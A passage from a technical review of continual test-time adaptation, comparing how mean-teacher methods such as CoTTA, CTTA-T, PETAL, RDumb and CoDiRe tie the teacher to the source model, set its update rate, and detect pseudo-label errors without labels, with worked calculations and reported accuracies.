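| PETAL | 41.1 | 44.5 | 31.5 | 40.8 |

Freezing raised all eight averages. But refreshing the normalisation statistics alone averaged 46.4% with batches of 64, and only AdaContrast did better than that.

A test on an image transformer without batch normalisation is closer to the situation of a language model. The unadapted transformer scored 39.8% on a long stream of 20 repeats of ImageNet-C. The experimenters first chose learning rates that suited the moving-teacher methods on a single pass. With these rates, all four methods scored between 33.9% and 38.4% on the long stream, below the unadapted model. With frozen teachers and the same rates, they scored between 39.4% and 43.5%. When the experimenters instead used true labels to tune each version on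 the long stream, the moving teachers scored between 40.6% and 42.8%, about the same as the frozen ones, so freezing mostly protected against a badly chosen learning rate.

Adaptation can still make the model worse when the teacher is frozen. At ten times its usual learning rate, RoTTA with a frozen teacher scored 4.1% on the long ImageNet-C stream, below the unadapted model's 18.0%.

Freezing the teacher can also remove a large improvement in accuracy. With batches of 64, CoTTA averaged 52.8% accuracy on the long ImageNet-C stream with a moving teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. On long streams of ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, freezing the teacher lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 39.5%. The source model θ0 performs poorly on ImageNet-C, so a teacher that is updated toward a better student can produce better labels than θ0.

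A slowly updated teacher's lead over a frozen one may not last on a longer stream. On 20 repeats of CIFAR10-C, CoTTA averaged 78.3% accuracy with a very slow teacher (α = 0.9999) and 68.4% with a frozen one. When the stream was extended to 100 repeats, or about 235,000 updates, the slow teacher's accuracy fell below the frozen teacher's.

One compromise is to update the teacher during a warm-up period and then freeze it. The experimenters froze it after the first of the 20 repeats. Compared with freezing CoTTA's teacher from the start, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 35.4% to 45.0%. On DomainNet-126, which tests a model trained on photographs on other kinds of pictures, it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 49.1%, below the unadapted model's 54.7%. The test also favors the warm-up, because the first repeat contained every domain that came later. In deployment, a new kind of input, such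 as the first Spanish question, might arrive after the teacher has been frozen.

Freezing the teacher does not increase memory use in the plain loop. It reduces memory use in CoTTA, because the teacher and the stored source model become the same set of weights.

### Restoring a few weights at a time

Restoration lets the teacher move but regularly returns some weights to their source values. The effect is easiest to calculate if restoration applies to the teacher, as in CTTA-T. Let w be the share of a teacher weight that comes directly from θ0. The moving average multiplies w by α at each update. If the weight then has probability p of returning to its source value, the average share becomes p + (1 − p)αw. This stops changing when

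w = p / (1 − (1 − p)α)

This is a calculation from the update rule, not an experimental result. With α = 0.99, the share settles at about 0.50 for p = 0.01 and 0.09 for p = 0.001. Without restoration, it would fall to zero. The share depends on the size of p relative to 1 − α, so p = 0.001 also gives about 0.50 if α is 0.999.

A direct share of one half doesn't keep the teacher at a fixed distance from the source, because the student may keep moving. The crude model used earlier shows how far both can drift. Suppose each step closes 1% of the student's distance from the teacher, and wrong labels also push the student by v, always in the same direction. The average distances of the student and teacher from θ0 then settle at these values:

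| Tie | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit |
| Frozen teacher | 100v | 0 |
| Restoring the student, p = 0.01 | 101v | 101v |
| Restoring the teacher, p = 0.01, α = 0.99 | 199v | 99v |
| Restoring the teacher, p = 0.01, α = 0.999 | 110v | 10v |
| Restoring the teacher, p = 0.001, α = 0.99 | 1,099v | 999v |

With every tie in the table, the teacher drifts a fixed distance from the source model instead of drifting without limit, although that distance is large when p is small. Freezing keeps the labels closest to the source model's, followed by restoring a slow teacher. This model of drift assumes a constant v, but a teacher nearer θ0 might produce fewer of the wrong labels that cause the drift, or more of them if the source model is poor on the new inputs.

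In CoTTA, Wang and colleagues restore the student only after updating the teacher from it. Liu and colleagues restore the teacher instead, to protect the weights that produce the answers. That reason fits their method, CTTA-T, because the student produces the answers there. In CoTTA the teacher answers, and a reset in the student reaches it only through the moving average. With α = 0.999, resetting a student weight shifts the teacher's weight at the next update by about a thousandth of the student's change. Restoring the teacher changes the labels at once, but the student's answers change only as it learns from them.

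Experiments on restoring the student do not follow the arithmetic. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* varied p in CoTTA on four long streams, with these accuracies:

| p | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 54.5 |
| 0.0001 | 54.7 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 52.9 |
| 0.001 | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| 0.01 | 53.7 | 24.8 | 35.6 | 13.7 |
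| 0.1 | 73.1 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 26.9 |
| Unadapted | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 |

The usual value of 0.001 did little better than no restoration on three streams and worse on DomainNet-126. Raising p to 0.01 halved CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C, although by the calculation it should limit drift more tightly. The calculation treats each weight separately, but the network's output depends on how the weights combine. With p = 0.01, the student's weights were reset at different times, on average 100 steps ago, and may no longer work well together. With p = 0.1, most of them are only a few steps from θ0, which could explain why accuracy partly recovers.

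These results make it harder to generalise from CTTA-T's large gain on text, which came from restoring the teacher. That gain may depend on which copy the program restores, on the shorter streams, or on the much smaller learning rate, which would keep the mix of restored and adapted weights close to θ0.

### Blending

ROID avoids the patchwork of reset and adapted weights. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* describes it as continually averaging the source weights with those of the model that gradient steps are updating. If each average takes 99% from the current weights and 1% from the source, a weight 0.02 above its source value moves to 0.0198 above it. Random restoration with p = 0.01 has the same average effect, but it resets about one weight in 100 to its source value and leaves the rest unchanged.

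Blending undoes useful changes as readily as harmful ones. At 1% per step, a change that training no longer reinforces shrinks by half in 69 steps. If a stream alternates between long runs of Spanish and Chinese questions, then during each Chinese run the model would largely lose what it had learned from the Spanish questions. Like restoration, blending needs an extra copy of the source weights in memory.

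### Choosing weights by importance

Instead of choosing weights at random, a program can estimate which ones matter. The usual measure is the diagonal Fisher information. For one weight, it is the squared derivative of the log probability of an answer:

F_i = (∂ log p / ∂θ_i)²

A weight with a derivative of 2 has an F of 4, and a weight with a derivative of 0.1 has an F of 0.01. A small change to the first weight affects the prediction far more. Without labels, the program has to compute F from the model's own answers to current inputs, so F measures a weight's importance to the current domain. A weight that matters only for Chinese may look unimportant while the inputs are in Spanish.

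PETAL uses Fisher information to choose which of CoTTA's weights to restore, and adds a penalty based on a probability distribution over the source model's weights. *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Tian and Lyu, 2024) reports an error of 31.5% for PETAL on CIFAR100-C, against 32.7% for CoTTA. On ImageNet-C, PETAL's error was higher than CoTTA's, at 66.7% against 62.6%. Choosing which weights to restore also did not prevent failure on long streams. With a moving teacher and batches of ten, PETAL's accuracy averaged 3.9% over 20 repeats of ImageNet-C.

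Tian and Lyu's own method, Parameter-Selective Mean Teacher, uses Fisher information in both copies. The student's loss gains the term

λ Σ F_i (θ_i,t − θ_i,t−1)²

which discourages rapid changes to important weights. It compares the current weights with the previous ones, not with θ0. A student that drifted slowly for 10,000 steps would incur almost no penalty at any of them, so the term is a brake and not a tie to the source.

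At each step, the method keeps some of the teacher's weights at their previous values and updates the rest with the moving average. The text describes the selected weights as the crucial ones, but the printed formula selects those with the lowest Fisher information. The best setting selects 3% of the weights. If the selection were random at each step, skipping 3% of the updates would have the same average effect as raising α from 0.999 to 0.99903. The effect could be larger if the same weights were selected every time, since they would stay at θ0.

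Even so, Tian and Lyu report lower errors. Their baseline had an error of 32.7% on CIFAR100-C. The selective teacher alone lowered it to 31.0%, the student's penalty alone to 30.6%, and both together to 30.1%. The baseline's errors match CoTTA's on all three datasets, and CoTTA includes random restoration, which does not appear in the new algorithm. Part of the gain may therefore come from leaving restoration out. The repeated test was also short, with three rounds of five corruptions, or about 750 updates. The error on foggy images fell from 13.4% in the first round to 10.1% in the third.

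Storing the importance estimates takes memory. In the same comparison, CoTTA used 1.23 GB, Parameter-Selective Mean Teacher 5.35 GB and PETAL 7.54 GB.

### Tying the answers instead of the weights

A loss term can keep the student's answers near the source model's and leave the weights free to move. If q is the teacher's probability for an answer, s the source model's and λ the strength of the extra term, the gradient on the student's logit is

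(p − q) + λ(p − s)

This is zero when p = (q + λs)/(1 + λ). For a review that the teacher calls positive with probability 0.9 and the source model with 0.6, a λ of 1 gives the student a target of 0.75. The teacher's probability then moves part of the way towards the student's, which lowers the next target. If nothing else pushed the student towards "positive", the probability would eventually return to 0.6.

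In PeTTA's tests, penalizing differences from the source model's answers worked much better than penalizing differences from its weights with a fixed strength. A likely reason is that many changes to the weights are harmless, and a weight penalty resists them all. Anti-CF, which did well on the text streams, restrains its answers in a similar way. However, an answer penalty covers only the inputs that arrive. While the model reads Spanish, nothing in the loss protects its answers to Chinese questions. The penalty also requires keeping the source model in memory and running a forward pass through it for every batch.

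### Full resets

A full reset removes all drift at once, along with everything the model has learned since the last reset. It uses the least memory of any method for keeping the teacher tied to the source model, because the program rarely needs the source weights and can keep them on disk.

RDumb resets on a fixed schedule, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* shows its accuracy dropping sharply after each reset on ImageNet-C. SAR resets only when the loss on a batch collapses. According to *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), this is meant to stop adaptation from diverging when batches are small or dominated by a few classes. The trigger is less informative in a teacher-student loop because the loss also falls when the teacher and student confidently agree, even if they are wrong.

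A program that resets a teacher-student loop must reset both the teacher and the student. If both have drifted a distance d from θ0 and the program resets only the student, the drifted teacher trains the student back towards its old position. In the crude model, with α = 0.999 and the student closing 1% of the gap per step, the two meet at 0.91d from θ0, so the reset removes only 9% of the drift.

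### An outside model as teacher

All these ties rely on the source model. In *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues instead use a separate teacher, CLIP, which they never update on the stream. CLIP learned from captioned images on the web and can classify images without training on the task.

Training a student directly on CLIP's labels gave poor results. On OfficeHome, a collection of photographs and drawings of everyday objects, CLIP scored 78.7%, but the student scored only 61.0%. On ImageNet-C, CLIP scored 35.9%, below the unadapted classifier's 39.1%, although the student reached 48.3%.

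Averaging the two models' predictions worked better. On ImageNet-C, a plain average without any training scored 48.0%, well above either model alone, which suggests that they often fail on different images. Chen and colleagues build their method, CoDiRe, on a weighted average in which each model's weight is proportional to the exponential of its highest probability. If CLIP's highest probability is 0.9 and the adapted classifier's is 0.5, CLIP gets a weight of e^0.9/(e^0.9 + e^0.5), or about 0.60. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, neither weight can exceed about 0.73. Chen and colleagues did not base the weights on entropy because one model typically has lower entropy and would dominate even when it was wrong.

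The student learns to match this average, with one added term that sharpens its predictions and another that keeps one class from dominating a batch. CoDiRe also resets the deeper layers when the direction in which the weights are moving suggests a new domain. It scored 60.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 59.6% for the best method without CLIP, and 80.4% on OfficeHome, only 1.7 points above CLIP alone. Removing any one of its four parts lowered ImageNet-C accuracy by at most 1.4 points, so the resets account for little of that accuracy.

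CoDiRe used 8.2 GiB of memory on ImageNet-C, compared with 18.4 for CoTTA and 1.7 for the unadapted classifier. It mainly assumes that a suitable outside model exists and that the developer can run it on every input. For text, the outside model would probably be a larger language model, which could often answer the question itself. The adapted classifier also supplies at least 27% of the blended label, so its errors can still affect its own training. A single pass through the corruptions is too short to show whether these errors accumulate.

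### When the source model is a poor guide

Tying the teacher to the source model helps only where that model is still a fair guide to the new inputs. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* tested this by adding random noise to the source weights before adaptation. As the noise increased, methods with frozen teachers usually lost accuracy at about the same rate as their original versions, and some lost it more slowly. This suggests that freezing the teacher does little extra harm when the source model is generally weak. The result may not carry over to shifts in the inputs, which can make a model repeat the same mistakes, because random noise may well produce scattered mistakes that a student can average out.

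In the text experiments, a strong tie to the source model would help on some inputs and hurt on others. On SearchQA, the large XLM-RoBERTa model got less than half of the gain from a frozen teacher that it could get from its own changing labels. On Japanese reviews, where the unadapted sentiment classifier did worse than random guessing, a strong tie would pull the student towards labels that are wrong more often than right. On questions with typing errors, where the source model still does fairly well, the same tie would prevent damage. A stream can contain all these kinds of input in turn, and a tie of fixed strength constrains the student equally on each.

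## How fast should the teacher follow the student?

With a fixed α, the teacher takes the same share of the student's weights after every batch, even if the student's last step was harmful. Two methods vary α during the stream and can respond to the same batch in opposite ways. CTTA-T makes the teacher follow the student faster when the inputs change a lot. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Roy, Moulick and colleagues, 2026) makes it follow more slowly when predictions look unreliable, which often happens just after a large change.

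### Following faster after a shift

CTTA-T looks for shifts in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input inside the model. It keeps a running covariance matrix, which records how those numbers have varied together over all the inputs so far. The matrix's principal directions are the ones along which the embeddings vary most. When a batch arrives, CTTA-T adds it to the matrix and recomputes the directions. If v_i is an old direction and v′_i the corresponding new one, then

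distance = Σ ‖v_i − v′_i‖²

α = 1 − distance

The method then maps α into a range between a lower bound and 1, but Liu and colleagues do not give the bound.

They reason that after a large shift the teacher's older knowledge is less relevant, so it should take more from the student, which is adapting to the new domain. After a small shift, the teacher should mostly keep what it has. They also derive the rule by choosing the new teacher that minimises

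distance × (new teacher − student)² + (1 − distance) × (new teacher − old teacher)²

The expression is indeed minimized at α = 1 − distance. But it already gives more weight to closeness to the student as the distance grows, so the derivation restates the idea without supporting it.

### Why a late shift barely registers

The distance is between the history and the history plus one batch, not between the history and the batch alone. If n inputs arrive after N earlier ones, their covariance gets a weight of n/(N + n), so the same shift has less effect on the distance as the history grows.

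Suppose the embeddings contain just two numbers, and the history has a variance of 2 along one axis and 1 along the other. A new batch has the same mean and variances, but its directions are turned by 45 degrees. If all batches are the same size, the rule gives these values:

| Earlier batches | Distance | α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.9999995 |

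With ten times as much history, the directions turn about a tenth as far, and the distance, which scales with the square of the turn, is about a hundredth as large. The long CTTA-T streams have about 2,200 batches, so by this calculation the teacher would barely change after a shift late in the stream.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and their distances could be much larger. When two directions have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can turn them sharply or swap their order. A large distance may then result from the nearly equal variances rather than a real change in the text.

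The formula also doesn't account for the arbitrary sign of principal directions. If v is a principal direction, so is −v, and a program may return either. A flipped sign adds ‖2v‖² = 4 to the distance even if the inputs haven't changed, while a real 90-degree turn adds only 2. Either would push α down to its lower bound. Some software uses a sign convention that prevents most flips, but the published formula doesn't require one.

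A better measure would compare the spaces that the leading directions span, using the matrix Σ v_i v_iᵀ. This matrix stays the same if a direction changes sign or two of the leading directions swap places. Computing it separately for the latest hundred batches and the hundred before them would also keep older batches from diluting new shifts. Liu and colleagues do not test either change.

### Does the adaptive rate help, or just a slower teacher?

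If dilution dominates, CTTA-T's teacher follows the student quickly at first but soon becomes nearly frozen, which could explain some of the method's gains. Without restoration, replacing the fixed α with the adaptive one raised the xTune model's exact match by an average of 4.0 points on the short streams and 11.8 on the long ones. A nearly frozen teacher would also help more on longer streams. The base model's gains differed much less, at 4.1 points on the short streams and 5.1 on the long ones. Testing a fixed α of 0.999 would show how much of the gain a slower teacher achieves without tracking shifts.

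Liu and colleagues compared CTTA-T with fixed values of 0, 0.5, 0.99 and 1.0 on a stream whose domain changed at steps 10, 15 and 19. They report that exact match fell sharply at the shifts and recovered slowly with the fixed values, while it held steady or improved with CTTA-T. They do not say whether the fixed-rate runs included restoration.

That omission matters mainly when α is 0.99. By the earlier formula, resetting 1% of the teacher's weights per step keeps the direct source share at about 0.50 when α is 0.99, but only 0.02 when α is 0.5. At α = 0, the next copy of the student overwrites the restored weights, and at α = 1, the teacher is already the source model.

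In the ablation with restoration, a fixed α of 0.99 never lost more than 0.93 points on any stream with either source model. So if the shift test included restoration, any large drops at 0.99 were probably brief. If it didn't, the test is weak evidence about the complete method, in which restoration already prevents most of the damage.

The test is also short. After 20 updates at α = 0.99, the source model's direct share of the teacher is still 0.82, and the learning rate is small, so this teacher should behave almost like a frozen one. If each step is one batch of 16 questions, a single question is worth 6.25 points, and chance could account for some of the rises and falls. The shifts come early, when a new batch still makes up 5% to 10% of the running covariance. A shift after 1,000 batches would be a much harder test of the rule.

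### Slowing down when predictions are uncertain

Roy and colleagues set α from the average entropy, e, of the student's predictions on a batch:

α = min(0.99 + 0.01e, 1)

An average entropy of 0.3 gives an α of 0.993, and an entropy of 1 or more freezes the teacher for that update. As in the Tent experiments, uncertain predictions were more often wrong, so the teacher should move less toward the student after an uncertain batch.

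Roy and colleagues use the teacher's entropy to justify their formula for how fast the teacher follows the student, but the formula uses the student's entropy. If the student has become confident in wrong answers, its low entropy makes the teacher absorb those errors faster. As a safeguard, the teacher resets to θ0 whenever the student's entropy falls below 0.2. The student keeps its weights, so it passes some of its drift back to the teacher.

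These settings would not suit a two-class sentiment classifier. Its entropy cannot exceed 0.69, so α could never rise above 0.997. When it gives one answer a probability of 0.95, its entropy is just below 0.2, so a batch of easy reviews that it labels correctly could trigger a reset. A developer would have to choose new thresholds, which is difficult without labels.

The table gives the errors in per cent with a fixed α of 0.999 and with the adaptive rule. The ImageNet-C stream has 5,000 images per corruption.

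| Test | Fixed α | Adaptive α |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| CIFAR100-C | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR10-C | 17.5 | 16.4 |

Without resets, the adaptive method's error on ImageNet-C was 59.9%, no better than with the fixed α. Roy and colleagues do not say whether the run with the fixed α included resets, so the 1.5-point improvement could come from the adaptive α, the resets or the combination.

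The search for good settings also suggests that the results vary by chance. One set of runs used a higher minimum α of 0.999 and reset thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3. If the entropy multiplier stayed at 0.01, the teacher would freeze whenever the entropy was above 0.1 and reset whenever it was lower, so it would remain at θ0 throughout. The threshold should then make no difference, yet the errors ranged from 59.9% to 60.9%. If chance alone can shift the error by one point, a gain of 1.5 points is less convincing.

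The gap is much larger on a longer stream, with 50,000 images per corruption. The fixed α gave an error of 70.2% and the adaptive method 57.5%. Robust Mean Teacher, which has a fixed α, no resets and similar losses, had an error of 69.9%, so the run with the fixed α may well have lacked resets too. RDumb's scheduled full resets gave a lower error than all three, at 53.2%. The adaptive method had a lower error than RDumb on shorter streams, but RDumb overtook it once each corruption had 7,500 to 10,000 images.

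Roy and colleagues' evidence for varying α is mixed. They tried fixed values from 0.8 to 0.999 on mild and severe corruptions. A slower teacher did better on the severe ones, and the choice hardly mattered on the mild ones. These results favour a teacher that is always slow. However, the best value differed between individual corruptions, so an adaptive rule might still improve on a fixed one.

### When each rule would be right

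The two rules look at different things, so they agree on some batches and disagree on others:

| Inputs | CTTA-T's teacher | Roy and colleagues' teacher |
|---|---|---|
| New form, student unsure | Faster | Slower |
| New form, student confident | Faster | Faster |
| Familiar form, student unsure | Slower | Slower |
| Familiar form, student confident | Slower | Faster |

Suppose a stream of English questions switches to Chinese and the model's predictions become less confident. When the teacher updates after the first Chinese batch, the student has taken only one gradient step on Chinese. Nearly everything else the student has learned since θ0 comes from English questions, so a faster teacher would mostly absorb those earlier changes, including any mistakes. Slowing the teacher down seems safer at that point.

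After a few dozen batches, the student may have learned something useful about Chinese. If the student's entropy falls, Roy and colleagues' rule speeds the teacher up. CTTA-T's rule slows the teacher down, because the Chinese questions are now part of the history and the distance has shrunk. CTTA-T's timing makes sense if the student adapts within a batch or two, or if the changes learned from English also help with Chinese.

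Roy and colleagues' rule fails when the student is confident and wrong. A classifier might confidently label a run of sarcastic restaurant reviews positive, and the teacher would then follow it faster. CTTA-T's rule would also speed up the teacher if the sarcasm changed the embeddings. The teacher's speed should depend on whether the student has become more accurate, which neither rule measures.

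### Tests with a better-informed teacher

Several 2026 experiments on large language models vary the teacher's speed more directly, though they are not label-free. They use self-distillation, in which the student sees only a question and writes an answer. The teacher, another copy of the same model, also sees extra information, such as an expert's demonstration, a correct solution or feedback. It computes its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer, and the student trains to match them. Experimenters can change only how the teacher's weights follow the student's while keeping the questions, the extra information and the loss the same.

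In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, on chemistry questions, medical questions and calls to software tools. Giving the teacher a demonstration raised the share of tool-call problems it solved from 42% to 100%.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared three teachers. A frozen teacher (α = 1) gave stable training but a weaker final model, because its labels did not reflect what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher (α = 0) made training diverge, because small random changes in the student's probabilities fed back into its own targets. A moving average was stable and gave the best result. Training at α = 0 diverged even though the teacher was given a good answer, so it could also diverge when adapting without labels.

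Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested more speeds and found that a fast average can seriously harm performance. They set α to 1 (a frozen teacher), 0.995, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. When they trained on mathematics, 0.99 gave the best overall results across six benchmarks and 0.95 the worst. When they trained on tool use, the frozen teacher was best, although 0.95 was competitive.

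The table compares the slowest and fastest teachers on the task each model trained for. Scores are per cent accuracy, and the mathematics score comes from AIME, a school competition.

| Training task | Before training | Frozen teacher | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.71 | 56.42 | 34.38 |
| Science | 50.54 | 69.46 | 72.26 |
| Tool use | 48.90 | 55.51 | 52.76 |
| Coding | 56.39 | 64.18 | 62.10 |

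The fast teacher gave the best results only on science, but it lowered accuracy on GPQA, a harder set of science questions, from 62.94% before training to 57.39%. With the frozen teacher, accuracy fell only to 61.62%. On mathematics, the fast teacher lost nearly all of the gain achieved with the frozen one.

Late in the mathematics training with α at 0.98 and 0.95, the predictions became less certain and the teacher and student disagreed more. Wang, Zhao and colleagues explain that the loss applies to every token, so a long answer reinforces a small error in the teacher many times. In a separate test, they also trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for the intermediate reasoning. This helped on tool use, where the reasoning was short, but hurt on mathematics and science. With long reasoning, the harm was greatest when the teacher changed quickly.

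### Copying the student at intervals

A moving average changes the teacher after every step. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried freezing the teacher for ten steps and then either replacing it with a copy of the student or taking a weighted average of 60% teacher and 40% student. The weighted average matches an α of 0.95, because ten moving-average updates at that α also replace about 40% of the old teacher (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Copying the student completely is equivalent to an α of 1 for nine steps and 0 for the tenth.

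The table gives accuracies after training on mathematics. The average also covers a second mathematics test, GPQA, logic puzzles and general knowledge.

| Teacher | AIME | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.71 | 67.43 |
| Frozen | 56.42 | 71.88 |
| Moving average, α = 0.95 | 34.38 | 65.34 |
| 40% mixed in every 10 steps | 55.00 | 71.84 |
| Complete copy every 10 steps | 57.50 | 72.94 |

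Mixing in 40% of the student every ten steps scored 6.5 points higher on average than the moving average it was designed to match. Lag does not explain the difference. If the student moves steadily by v per step, the moving average trails it by 19v, and the teacher that takes 40% trails it by 15v to 25v, or about 20v on average. A teacher that copies the student completely trails by at most 10v, and it also scores higher than the moving average.

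The crude model of student and teacher cannot explain the gap either. If one bad batch pushes the student away from the teacher and each later step closes 1% of the distance between them, the student ends up displaced by about 0.84 of the push with the moving average and 0.79 with the 40% updates. The model leaves out how the labels respond to a change in the weights. A teacher that stays fixed for ten steps gives the student consistent targets, and an error in one step cannot affect the labels for the next few. That probably matters more in a language model writing long answers than in a linear calculation.

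Replacing the teacher's weights with a full copy of the student's beat keeping the teacher frozen on all five tests, but by only 1.06 points on average. With a frozen teacher, the student's predictions gradually moved closer to the teacher's during training, which left the student with less to learn. Each copy made the two differ again, because the new teacher combined the student's latest weights with the extra information.

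Freezing the teacher can keep the labels stable, but it did not stop the student from losing other skills when the tasks changed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, its mathematics score fell from 56.42% after the first stage to 34.38% at the end, and its tool-use score fell from 48.90% before any training to 9.93% at the end. With α at 0.95, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero. A model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards whole answers, finished above the original model in every category.

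### Why the studies disagree about frozen teachers

The evidence is mixed on whether refreshing the teacher helps. *UniSD* (2026) found a gain of at most 0.3 points over a frozen teacher in a test with one random seed, which is too small to distinguish from chance. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation* found that every refreshed teacher did better than a frozen one.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study compared. Shenfeld and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with a moving average that worked, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues saw their largest losses with a moving average at α = 0.95, which keeps only 60% of the old teacher after ten updates. Their average at α = 0.99 did better overall than the frozen teacher on mathematics, consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' result. Depending on α, a moving average can therefore improve results or lose nearly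 all of the gain.

The value of refreshing the teacher also depends on how far the student has overtaken it. Early in training, the two have similar weights, so replacing the teacher with a new copy of the student adds little. Later, the frozen teacher's labels may be worse than what the student can produce. Shenfeld and colleagues usually trained for two passes over the data when teaching a skill and four when teaching new facts, which gives the student time to overtake the teacher. The type of task also matters. In *Denser ≠ Better*, the frozen teacher was the best choice for tool use but not for mathematics.

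In all these experiments, the extra information pushes the student towards better answers, so a later copy of the student is likely to be a better teacher. Without labels, the student may have become worse, and copying it would turn its mistakes into the next pseudo-labels. Refreshing the teacher therefore works better in these tests than it would on a label-free stream. But fast averages should still do harm on such a stream, because they did harm even when the teacher had good information.

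Kumar and colleagues' gradual self-training is a precedent for periodic copying, since it replaces the whole labelling model once per domain. Errors can grow with each replacement, so copying the student less often would pass on its errors less often, provided each shift is small enough for the old teacher to label the new inputs accurately.

Copying at intervals also has a practical advantage over a moving average, because the teacher stays fixed between copies. The developer can compare the student with it and keep the old teacher if the student seems to have become worse. Making that decision during deployment requires a way to estimate the student's accuracy without labels.

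## How can errors be noticed when there are no labels?

A program can check each pseudo-label before the student trains on it, or it can estimate the model's accuracy over many batches and stop training when the estimate falls. Both checks usually rely on the model's confidence, because the model tends to assign lower probabilities to wrong answers than to right ones. But self-training also raises confidence in wrong answers, so confidence becomes a less reliable sign of errors as adaptation continues.

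### Filtering labels by confidence

The simplest filter discards a pseudo-label if its probability is too low or the prediction's entropy is too high. SAR trains only on inputs whose prediction entropy is below a limit, usually 0.4 times the largest possible value. With two possible answers the limit is 0.28, so SAR trains on a review only if the model gives either answer a probability above about 0.92.

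Filtering out low-confidence labels works when the wrong labels have low confidence. Suppose instead that the classifier gets 30 of 100 reviews wrong, mostly sarcastic ones that it labels positive with high confidence. If the filter keeps 40 of the 70 correct labels and 25 of the 30 wrong ones, the share of wrong labels rises from 30% to 38%.

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) reports that as Tent collapsed on CIFAR100-C, its confidence rose while its accuracy fell, and its predictions concentrated on a few classes. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore accept more pseudo-labels as they became less accurate.

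Liu and colleagues found that using a confidence filter on text did worse than using no filter, which they attribute to overconfident wrong predictions. Yet a similar filter helped OIL greatly on natural speech-recognition errors. A developer without labels cannot tell in advance which result to expect.

### CTTA-T's consistency score

CTTA-T replaces the confidence filter with a step called refine-then-filter. It first computes the entropy of the teacher's prediction. If the entropy is below 0.4 log C, where C is the number of possible answers, the label goes to the student unchanged. For a text of 384 positions, a common input length, the limit is 2.38, the entropy of an even split among about 11 positions. A confidently wrong label therefore reaches the student unchecked, as does one that splits its probability evenly between two dates.

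For less certain predictions, CTTA-T runs the teacher N times with dropout and stacks the results in a matrix P, with one row per run and one column per answer. It then applies a singular value decomposition:

P = UΣVᵀ

Each column of V is a pattern of answers across the runs, and the matching singular value σ_i on the diagonal of Σ measures the pattern's strength. The score for answer j is

s_j = Σ σ_i V_ji

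If the highest score is below a threshold τ, CTTA-T discards the label. Otherwise, it corrects the teacher's probabilities using softmax(s) as the weights.

The published formulas are enough to check this by hand, although the code may differ. If all N runs give the same probabilities p, there is only one pattern, and the score is √N × p. Liu and colleagues' appendix gives matching values at the two extremes, about √N for a confident prediction and √N/C for a uniform one. In this case, the score adds no information beyond the average confidence. For N = 5, for example, their τ of 1.2 is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.54. An error that every run shares therefore gets the same score as a correct answer with the same probability.

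The score can even go up when the runs disagree. Suppose three of five runs give the first answer a probability of 1, and the other two give the second answer a probability of 1. The first answer's score is √3, or 1.73. If all five runs had given it 0.6, its score would have been 1.34. The first answer's average probability is 0.6 in both cases, so a consistency score should be higher when the runs agree, but this formula gives a higher score when they contradict each other.

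The signs of V's columns are arbitrary, like those of CTTA-T's principal directions. If the sign is reversed, the score for unanimous runs becomes −√N × p, and the filter discards the label however consistent the runs were.

The correction then makes the remaining labels more uniform, as in the earlier worked example. Still, Liu and colleagues found that correcting labels without discarding any worked better than leaving them unchanged, and that combining correction with discarding worked best. If the code matches the formula, correction may help because it replaces doubtful labels with nearly uniform ones, which do little to push the student toward any particular wrong answer.

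### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

AETTA, a method by Lee and colleagues, estimates a model's accuracy over a stream of inputs. For each input, it compares the model's normal prediction with ten predictions made with dropout, and it uses the share that differ as its first estimate of the error rate.

The reasoning comes from earlier work on separately trained models. Suppose 80% of the models label each review in a group positive and 20% label it negative, and 80% of the reviews really are positive. Two models picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A single model picked at random is wrong if it labels a positive review negative or a negative one positive, which also has a total probability of 0.32. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate, as long as the share of models giving an answer matches the share of inputs for which that answer is right.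 AETTA treats the dropout runs as if they were separate models.

After a collapse this match no longer holds, because nearly every run gives the same favoured answer. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by

(E / E_max)⁻³

where E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and E_max is its largest possible value. If the average prediction for a batch of reviews is 60% positive, the factor is 1.09. At 90% positive it is 9.7, which turns a disagreement of 5% into an estimated error of 48%. The factor would be just as large if 90% of the reviews really were positive.

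Question answering would distort the estimate even more. Suppose a model answers a batch of 16 questions correctly and confidently, with each answer at a different position. The predictions cover only 16 of 384 positions, so AETTA would multiply any disagreement by 9.9.

Lee and colleagues tested AETTA on image classifiers adapted with six methods, including Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy on each batch of 64 images. The streams ran through fifteen corruptions without resets.

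| Basis of the estimate | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
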